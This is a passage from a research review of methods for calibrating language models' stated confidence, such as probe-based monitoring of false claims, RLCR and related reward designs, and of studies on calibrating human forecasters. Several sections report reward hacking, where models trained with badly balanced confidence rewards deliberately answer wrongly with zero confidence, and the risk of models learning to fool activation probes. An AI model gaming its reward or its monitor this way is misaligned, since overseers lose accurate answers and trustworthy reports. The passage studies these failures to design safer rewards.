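A user who has the trained model without the probes gets only the first 10 points. The original model already achieved a reduction of around 31% with the same monitoring and its own untrained replies inserted. The complete system also generated 32 replies to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best, so training doesn't account for all of the remaining gain.

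Of every 100 false claims, the monitor caught 56, of which the model corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. This still came closer than the steering methods to attaching doubt to the particular claim that warrants it. Prasad and colleagues don't score a stated probability, so their results show fewer errors and more useful retractions, but not whether the model's confidence became better calibrated.

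The reward probes were also better than Gemma's own written 1-to-10 ratings at choosing the best of 256 replies, with a success rate nearly 15 points higher. That fits the view that models express their internal signals poorly, but some of the gap may come from the extra supervision the probes received from graded examples.

Training against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to change the activations the probe measures instead of the behaviour it is meant to detect. However, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that refitting a linear probe restored detection. Prasad and colleagues guarded against the problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's replies. The trained model could then raise its reward only by writing different text, because the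 probes did not measure its own activations.

They also ran several checks for text that scored well on the probes without being more accurate. The stronger model with web search graded the final claims and replies, so the 58% doesn't depend on the probes' scores. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer, and a judge preferred its answers 50.9% of the time in a blind comparison. Selecting replies with the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's.

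That last check shows that the probes still ranked replies usefully, but a probe can keep its ranking while its cutoff fails, as happened with the old probe in the logic puzzles. This failure is a greater risk for the monitor, which runs on the trained model and flags claims at a fixed cutoff of 0.7. At that cutoff, 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The same kind of grader supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so its mistakes could affect both the probes and the evaluation. The researchers therefore audited samples by hand.

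## Training with scored confidence reports

A correctness-only reward lets stated confidence drift, so an obvious remedy is to score the confidence as well. Damani and colleagues did this with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of the confidence:

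reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer scores 2q − q² and a wrong one scores −q². Full confidence scores 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, while zero confidence scores 0 either way.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score:

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model gives Glasgow a 60% chance of being the right city and York 30%. If it reports those probabilities as its confidence, answering Glasgow has an expected reward of 0.36 and answering York has 0.09. A deliberately false answer with zero confidence earns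 0.

This reward is exactly twice the score obtained earlier by averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over every confidence threshold.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question needs two particular paragraphs, and the researchers removed neither, one or both of them, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation that had pushed Bereket and Leskovec's forecasts to extremes. They then tested the model on HotpotQA with both paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Each cell gives the HotpotQA result first and the average for the unfamiliar datasets second:

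| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Same model, answer's token probability | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
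| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict from the question and the written solution whether the answer is right.

After correctness-only training, the model stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer, so its ECE was about equal to its error rate. RLCR removed nearly all of that miscalibration on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by 0.9 points. But most of the improvement came from lowering the model's confidence overall. Stating 63% confidence in every answer would have cut the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.233, and RLCR reached 0.21.

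RLCR's results on unfamiliar datasets are more impressive. A constant forecast carried over from HotpotQA would have a Brier score of about 0.25 on them. The separate classifier did slightly worse than that, and RLCR did clearly better. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still large. They also found that when the model gave several incompatible answers to one unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

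Results on a single dataset can be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model looked well calibrated just by always stating a confidence between 85% and 100%.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the reward from that of the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. They conclude that the reward matters more. This is true for calibration, but without the analysis the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unfamiliar datasets, about what a constant forecast would get. The analysis may therefore supply much of the useful variation in confidence between questions. But the model had always written an analysis in training, so skipping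 it may have disrupted the confidence report for other reasons.

RLCR did less well on mathematics. Its ECE was 0.10, the same as the classifier's, but its AUROC was 0.67 against the classifier's 0.78. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, closed that gap. However, this version's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, partly because it put stray numbers in the answer field of non-mathematical questions. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

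### When a proper score rewards a wrong answer

RLCR depends on the balance between its two terms. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the penalty for inaccurate confidence. The doubled penalty is still strictly proper, so for any given answer the best confidence to state is still p. But the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes:

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The expected reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5. If p is 0.3 and the model states 30%, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.7² = 0.02 for a right answer and −2 × 0.3² = −0.18 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of zero, and neither ECE nor the Brier score would reveal the problem.

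The problem is worse with the log score. If the reward is correctness plus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward until p reaches about 0.65. Weighting correctness more heavily lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the penalty for being right at near-zero confidence has no limit.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. Trained with the log score, it answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. Trained with RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score didn't collapse in this way (59.5%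 accuracy and an ECE of 0.07), so a flawed reward doesn't always produce the behaviour it favours.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. They consider any reward that pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and set three conditions:

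- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at q = p.
- When the model states q = p, its expected reward rises with p.

Checking the third condition turns out to be easy. The honest expected reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and its slope is:

f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

The part in square brackets is zero because the second condition puts the peak at q = p. The slope is therefore the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn at the same confidence. That difference grows with confidence, so a developer only has to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. RLCR passes this check because both answers earn 0 there, but the doubled penalty fails it because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

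At any confidence q, RLCR's reward is 2q higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. This difference is never negative, but it is small when q is small. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a correctness-only reward, either improvement adds 0.10. RLCR therefore never discourages a better answer, but it provides a weaker incentive to improve on the model's hardest questions.

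### Failure on the hardest questions

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a range of rewards. These are the accuracies on HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed two source paragraphs at random:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
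| Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

When the reward scored only confidence, the model stopped giving right answers. With the doubled penalty, it lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, as expected from the algebra. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer could easily miss these losses, because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it attempts.

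The doubled penalty's effect varied widely across other datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to zero at every level, although the correctness-only model solved 39% to 53% of them. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the penalty did almost no harm even on the hard problems, where accuracy was 31.9% against 32.3%. Tan and colleagues leave open why the effects differed. Perhaps the model either nearly always solves or nearly always fails each of the hard BigMath problems. It would then gain little from deliberate errors, since an honest report of near-zero confidence already earns about 0.

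They also made the log score safe by multiplying it by about 0.19 and keeping confidence from going below about 0.5%. These changes limit the penalty for a right answer the model had given low confidence. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the model trained only on correctness.

### Valid rewards with different biases

Many rewards meet all three conditions, but they differ in how heavily they penalise overstating p relative to understating it. RLCR's penalty for misstating p is (q − p)², so overstating by 20 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating by 20. The Brier-log hybrid instead gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If p is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.047. Under this reward, a model that can't estimate p exactly does better to err on the low side.

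Tan and colleagues also built rewards that penalise understated confidence more. They ranked all the rewards by how much they favoured overconfidence, and the trained models' average overconfidence mostly followed that order. The exception was one model that often failed to produce a readable answer.

The small size of the penalty may be a cause as well as its direction. With the reward closest to the overconfident end, the penalty is about 0.004 for overstating a probability of 0.7 by 20 points and 0.006 for understating it by the same amount, while RLCR's penalty is 0.04 for either error. Penalties this small give only a weak training signal for correcting a model that starts out overconfident.

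Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that training preserves accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, the model trained with the Brier-log hybrid solved 33% of easy problems, 23% of medium ones and 29% of hard ones, against 53%, 39% and 42% with the correctness-only reward. The conditions describe which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find that behaviour. At p = 0.3, the hybrid's expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for RLCR, so it rewards attempts at hard problems even less.

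### Scoring confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model report its confidence in its answer (a) and in its reasoning (r). They keep RLCR's reward for the answer and subtract a penalty of λ₁(a − r)² when the answer is right and λ₂r² when it is wrong, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The idea is that a model should be confident in an answer only if it is also confident in the reasoning behind it.

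With both penalties, the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have strength 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. The reward therefore encourages some underconfidence, which may help if training would otherwise leave the model overconfident.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on six unfamiliar datasets. AUROC, Brier score and ECE in the table are for the unfamiliar datasets:

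| Model | Reward | Mathematics accuracy | Unfamiliar accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
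| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) | Correctness only | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 43.3% | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC lowered ECE for all three models, but it improved discrimination only for Qwen3-8B. For the other two, it mainly lowered confidence to be closer to accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, both methods still had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast at the model's accuracy, which would score about 0.25.

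A test that switched off each penalty in turn supports this reading. Training with only the penalty on wrong answers gave the lowest ECE (0.15) and the lowest AUROC (0.53). The model can avoid that penalty by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, so in theory the penalty shouldn't affect its confidence in the answer. But the model writes both numbers in the same response, so training that lowers one probably lowers the other.

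The reruns of RLCR may matter more than the new method. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics, but Lee and Lee found losses of 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points for the Llama model. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA instead, RLCR's AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.57, below the 0.68 that Damani and colleagues reported. RLCR's ability to pick out errors on new kinds of question therefore looks less dependable than the original results suggest, although the test sets differ, so this is not an exact replication. RLCR's effect on the overall level of confidence held up in every comparison.

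### Scoring the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A model can't profit from deliberate errors if training adjusts only the confidence it gives to a finished answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with supervised fine-tuning. The model answers a question, and the researchers read the probabilities it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 at the point where it would write the number. If wᵢ is the probability of stating i%, the loss is:

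Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the average Brier score over all the confidences the model might have stated. Its expected value is Σ wᵢ (i/100 − p)² plus p(1 − p), which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest p. If p is 0.667, for example, the model should always write 67. Reinforcement learning has to try out different confidences and compare their rewards, but the gradient of this loss directly gives the adjustment for all 101 probabilities. The loss requires one graded answer per question and no estimate of the success rate.

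Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA examples, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. The last two columns average their results on four unfamiliar datasets:

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
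| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Discrimination improved for all three models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so the training did more than lower their confidence. But after training with the same loss, Qwen had an ECE of 0.42 on the kind of question it had trained on. A proper loss is minimized when reported confidence matches the probability of being correct, but training can stop well short of that minimum.

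The training also carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. When the Llama model expressed its uncertainty in its own words and GPT-4o converted the wording into a percentage, the average AUROC over all five datasets rose from 0.62 before training to 0.68 after.

They also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, while GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers had 0.164 and 0.595. The Llama model has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the text of the question and answer. This kind of training may therefore partly teach a model to recognise hard questions and implausible answers, which doesn't require knowledge of its own internal state.

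Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction with reinforcement learning. Starting from the correctness-only model, they used only the Brier penalty as the reward and trained only the analysis and the confidence, not the answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, whereas it fell to zero when they trained the whole response on the same penalty. ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned little beyond its average accuracy. They suggest that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point because its outputs had become too uniform.

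### A new signal or a better readout

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that scoring confidence mainly helps a model put an existing signal into words. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with the same reward RLCR uses, which is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while average stated confidence fell from 86.9% to 40.3% and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166.

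A constant forecast would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, and so would the original reports with their average overconfidence subtracted. The trained reports did much better, so they must separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is a safer measure here than the ECE, because the paper's ECE for the original model (0.383) is lower than the model's average overconfidence (0.523), which is impossible if both are computed on the same answers.

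Guo and colleagues then compared the model before and after training:

- Token by token, its output probabilities had changed most at the digit that states the confidence, and much less in the reasoning.
- At that digit, the pattern of similarities between activations for different questions was almost the same as before in every layer.
- They applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to earlier layers as well. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up with high confidence. After training, the late layers sent many wrong answers toward low numbers.

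They also trained a version of the model to insert a marker into its reasoning whenever it was unsure. This version's weights changed about as much as the confidence-trained model's, but its late-layer activations changed much more. The small change in the confidence-trained model's activations therefore isn't just the result of a small update to that model's weights.

These results are consistent with a change in the late readout, but they don't establish it. The similarity measure summarises the whole pattern of activations, so it could miss a change along one direction that matters for confidence. The final step reads the last layer, so a preference for low numbers will tend to show up late wherever the model computes it.

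Guo and colleagues also found that replacing the activations at the confidence digit had almost no effect on the output, less than replacing them at random points in the reasoning. This suggests that the model gathers the relevant information earlier and uses it when it writes the number, much as Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3. Guo and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because they changed one token at a time.

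On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that the token probabilities of the correctness-only model had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. The stated confidence therefore separated correct from incorrect answers no better than a signal already present in a model trained without RLCR. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the models' written responses, with and without RLCR's analysis of its uncertainty. The analysis helped classifiers of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference to one of 7 billion, which suggests that it mostly states what a capable model could already infer from the solution.

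The results on unfamiliar datasets fit the translation account less well. RLCR's reports had an AUROC of 0.68 on those datasets, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities and 0.58 for the classifier. The extra information could have been in the original model's activations, or training could have created it. Researchers could test this by training a probe to predict correctness from the original model's activations and comparing it with the trained model's reports on the same answers. If the probe did at least as well on unfamiliar questions, the signal was already in the original model, and an operator could have displayed it without retraining.

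## What research on forecasters shows about correcting confidence

Researchers who study human forecasters have long faced the same choice between adding information and improving how forecasters report their confidence. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts and volunteers state probabilities for future events, and researchers then compare those probabilities with the outcomes. Researchers can improve the probabilities in three ways: by applying a fixed rule to them, training the forecasters, or giving the forecasters better information.

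Fixed rules, better information and training act on different parts of the Brier score. A fixed rule, like any recalibration table, can remove calibration error but can't raise resolution. Better information raises resolution because the forecaster can give different probabilities to events that looked alike before, but it can also add calibration error if the forecaster gives it too much weight. Training can affect both parts by teaching people to lower probabilities that are generally too high or to use what they already know more consistently. None of these methods changes the outcome variance, which depends only on the events.

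### Practice with feedback

The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed routine forecasts and experiments in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. The usual explanation is feedback, because someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain learns the result the next day, hundreds of times a year. That is plausible, but routine forecasts can't isolate the effect of feedback, since forecasters also have computer predictions and long records of past weather.

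In the first experiment of *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with only three sessions, showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) also found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence.

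Such fast learning suggests that people mostly learned something simple, such as to say 75% when they would have said 90%. Someone could have made the same correction using a table of their past results. The language-model results look similar. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 training examples, and in the reruns of RLCR, the overall drop in confidence carried over to new datasets more reliably than the ability to pick out errors.

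### The Good Judgment experiments

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament between university teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments during it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which had 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012.

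The first year began with 2,246 participants. Some took about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events happen, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone and others shared information in teams. After the first year, the researchers called the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five teams.

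The paper uses Brier's original scale. Halving its scores for the second year gives figures comparable with the others in this report, since most of the questions had two outcomes:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
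| Teams, probability training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training improved individuals' scores by 0.01 to 0.02, a good result for 45 minutes. Working in a team helped more, and it still helped after the researchers adjusted for how early and how often people forecast. The largest change in the table was the 0.10 improvement in untrained individuals' scores between a question's first week and its last, as news came in and less time remained for surprises. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last.

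The researchers selected superforecasters for their past accuracy and then had them work together, so the results don't show how much of their success came from talent and how much from teamwork. But their scores didn't fall back toward the average in the second year, so their first-year success wasn't just luck.

Mellers and colleagues found that training, teams and the elite groups all improved calibration and resolution. Correcting general overconfidence can explain only a little of the gain. The project's forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points on average. Removing that with a uniform shift would improve the Brier score by 0.03², or about 0.001, whereas teams of untrained people beat untrained individuals by 0.035 to 0.05.

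### Forecasts that are too cautious

Intelligence analysts tend to be underconfident, unlike most language models, which are overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. The remaining miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, as Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options. Events the analysts considered likely happened even more often than their forecasts implied.

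Mandel also explained that an intelligence organisation could reduce this error by remapping its forecasts, without retraining anyone. One rule squares the odds. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, which become 9 to 1, or 90%. A forecast of 25% becomes 10%, and 50% stays the same. Suppose half of an agency's forecasts are 75%, for events that happen 90% of the time, and half are 25%, for events that happen 10% of the time. The rule lowers the Brier score from 0.1125 to 0.09 and leaves resolution unchanged.

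The same rule would make an overconfident forecaster worse. A model that states 90% and is right 70% of the time would state almost 99%. Methods that can only lower confidence, such as SteerConf's formula or Ji and colleagues' added hedging, would harm underconfident forecasts like the analysts'. An operator therefore needs past outcomes to know whether to raise or lower confidence.

The operator's choice of outcomes may also matter. People are usually most overconfident on hard tasks, but these analysts were more underconfident on hard forecasts than on easy ones. A correction fitted to their easy forecasts would have been too small for the hard ones, and one based on the usual pattern would have gone in the wrong direction.

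A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used phrases such as "likely" that the researchers could translate into numbers. It again found underconfidence, though some of it may come from the translation. If an analyst writes "likely" to mean 90% and the researcher codes it as 75%, the analyst will look underconfident even if their beliefs are accurate. But a reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% would still be misled, so correcting the number is useful in either case.

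### Bias, information and noise

To explain why training and teamwork helped, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses the Good Judgment data using a model that splits forecasting skill into three components. Bias is a consistent tendency to judge events as more or less likely than the evidence supports. Partial information measures how much a forecaster's judgement varies with the outcome. Noise is variation in judgement that is unrelated to the outcome, such as a reaction to an irrelevant news story.

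They illustrate this with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. One forecaster knows nothing about the flips. Another knows the result of the first. A biased forecaster also knows the first result but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A noisy forecaster hears the results of two flips and trusts both, although one of them isn't part of the game. Their forecasts have these scores:

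| Forecaster | States | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Informed | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Biased | 0% or 60% | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.13 |
| Noisy | 0% or 100% | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.25 |

The noisy forecaster has some useful information but does worse than the one who knows nothing. On a reliability diagram, the noise would look like extreme overconfidence, because events forecast at 100% happen half the time and events forecast at 0% happen one time in six. Replacing those forecasts with 50% and 17% would remove the calibration error, but the Brier score would still be 0.167.

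Averaging many forecasts does better here than recalibrating one. Suppose many forecasters know the same real flip, and each mistakes a different irrelevant flip for the other real one. Their average forecast is 0% if the known flip is a tail and close to 50% if it is a head, which recovers the informed forecaster's score of 0.125. So when noise causes the overconfidence, recalibrating a single report recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

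For real events, the model uses a hidden variable Z*, with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. A second variable, Z₀, stands for the forecaster's reading of the evidence. The components are then:

- bias = mean of Z₀ − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z₀ and Z*
- noise = variance of Z₀ − covariance of Z₀ and Z*

To estimate bias, noise and information, Satopää and colleagues have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Someone with information γ and noise δ who allowed for the noise would make the same kind of forecasts as a noise-free person with information γ²/(γ + δ). In the coin game this is 0.0625²/0.1875, or 0.021, which is the noisy forecaster's resolution. If some forecasters partly discount their own noise, the model will misestimate how much noise and information they have.

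Under that assumption, training, teams and the selection of superforecasters all worked mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to correct biases. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the results, describes the noise reduction as small for training and large for teams. Teams also had better information in the short term and less bias in the long term, and the superforecasters improved in much the same ways.

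Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also reduce bias and extract more information.

Noise may matter for language models too. For GPT-3.5, repeating one prompt gave much of SteerConf's gain in discrimination. Steering and training studies mostly treat overconfidence as a bias to subtract. If some of it is run-to-run noise, averaging several confidence reports would be an easy control to include.

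### When forecasters compete for rank

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only from someone who wants the best expected score. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who also want to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their actual beliefs.

For example, suppose 11 people enter a contest to forecast three independent events, and all believe that each event has a 70% chance. If everyone states 70%, they tie, and each has a 9% chance of the prize. Someone who instead states 100% for all three events wins outright if all of them happen, a 34% chance (0.7³). Exaggerating almost quadruples that person's chance of winning, but it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

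Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this incentive to exaggerate can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, because their reports overstate beliefs that may be accurate. A decision maker who understands the incentive can partly undo the exaggeration, but more calibration training would not address the cause.

Forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate when the reward depends on finishing first, but not merely because their scores are compared. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares two forecasters on a question that resolves "yes" with 100 × ln(q/r), where q is one forecaster's probability and r is the rival's. This equals 100 × (ln q − ln r). Since ln r doesn't depend on q, the first forecaster still gets the best expected score by stating their true belief.

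The Good Judgment Project paid participants the same amount whatever their accuracy, but it displayed the top 10% in each condition on leaderboards. Some participants may have overstated their confidence to reach the leaderboards, though the effect was probably not large, since average overconfidence was 3 points. A company that enters many versions of an AI forecaster and advertises only the winner would have a stronger reason to make some versions' forecasts extreme.

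### Training AI forecasters on outcomes

Developers can apply all three kinds of improvement to AI forecasters, and often do so at once. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained language models on the results of past forecasting questions and tested them on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The best model trained on 10,000 questions had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. The paper's comparisons imply Brier scores of 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043.

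Training closed about a quarter of the gap between the original model and the market. Some of that improvement may have come from formatting, because Turtel and colleagues gave a score of 0.25 whenever a model failed to state a readable probability.

Calibration explains little of the remaining gap between the model and the market. If stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies by about the same amount in every bin, the calibration term of the Brier score is roughly the square of the ECE. That is 0.0045 for the model and 0.0018 for the market, so calibration accounts for less than 0.003 of the 0.048 difference in Brier score. The rest is a difference in resolution, since both forecast the same questions and the outcome variance was therefore the same. Unless the model's errors were concentrated in a few bins, perfectly correcting its stated probabilities would still have left it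 with a much worse Brier score than the market.

More recent work therefore also trains models to look for information. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web, forecasts events that haven't happened yet and receives a reward of minus the Brier score when they resolve. Its search queries count as actions in training, so a good forecast also reinforces the searches that led to it. The researchers trained agents for eight consecutive days and report better predictions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses a similar reward on 2,113 past Polymarket questions and filters out information published after each forecast date. Without these filters, the agent could learn to look up the answers and appear to forecast better.

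These rewards depend on single outcomes, which are partly luck. If an event with a 20% chance happens, a forecast of 90% earns a far higher reward than the correct forecast of 20%. The luck averages out over many questions, but Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to rationalise it.

### AI forecasters against the best people

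In its FutureEval contests, Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which it chooses using separate questions. It combines the members' forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team's average scores on the scale described above, where zero is a tie, were:

| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
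| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By summer 2026 that difference had shrunk to 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

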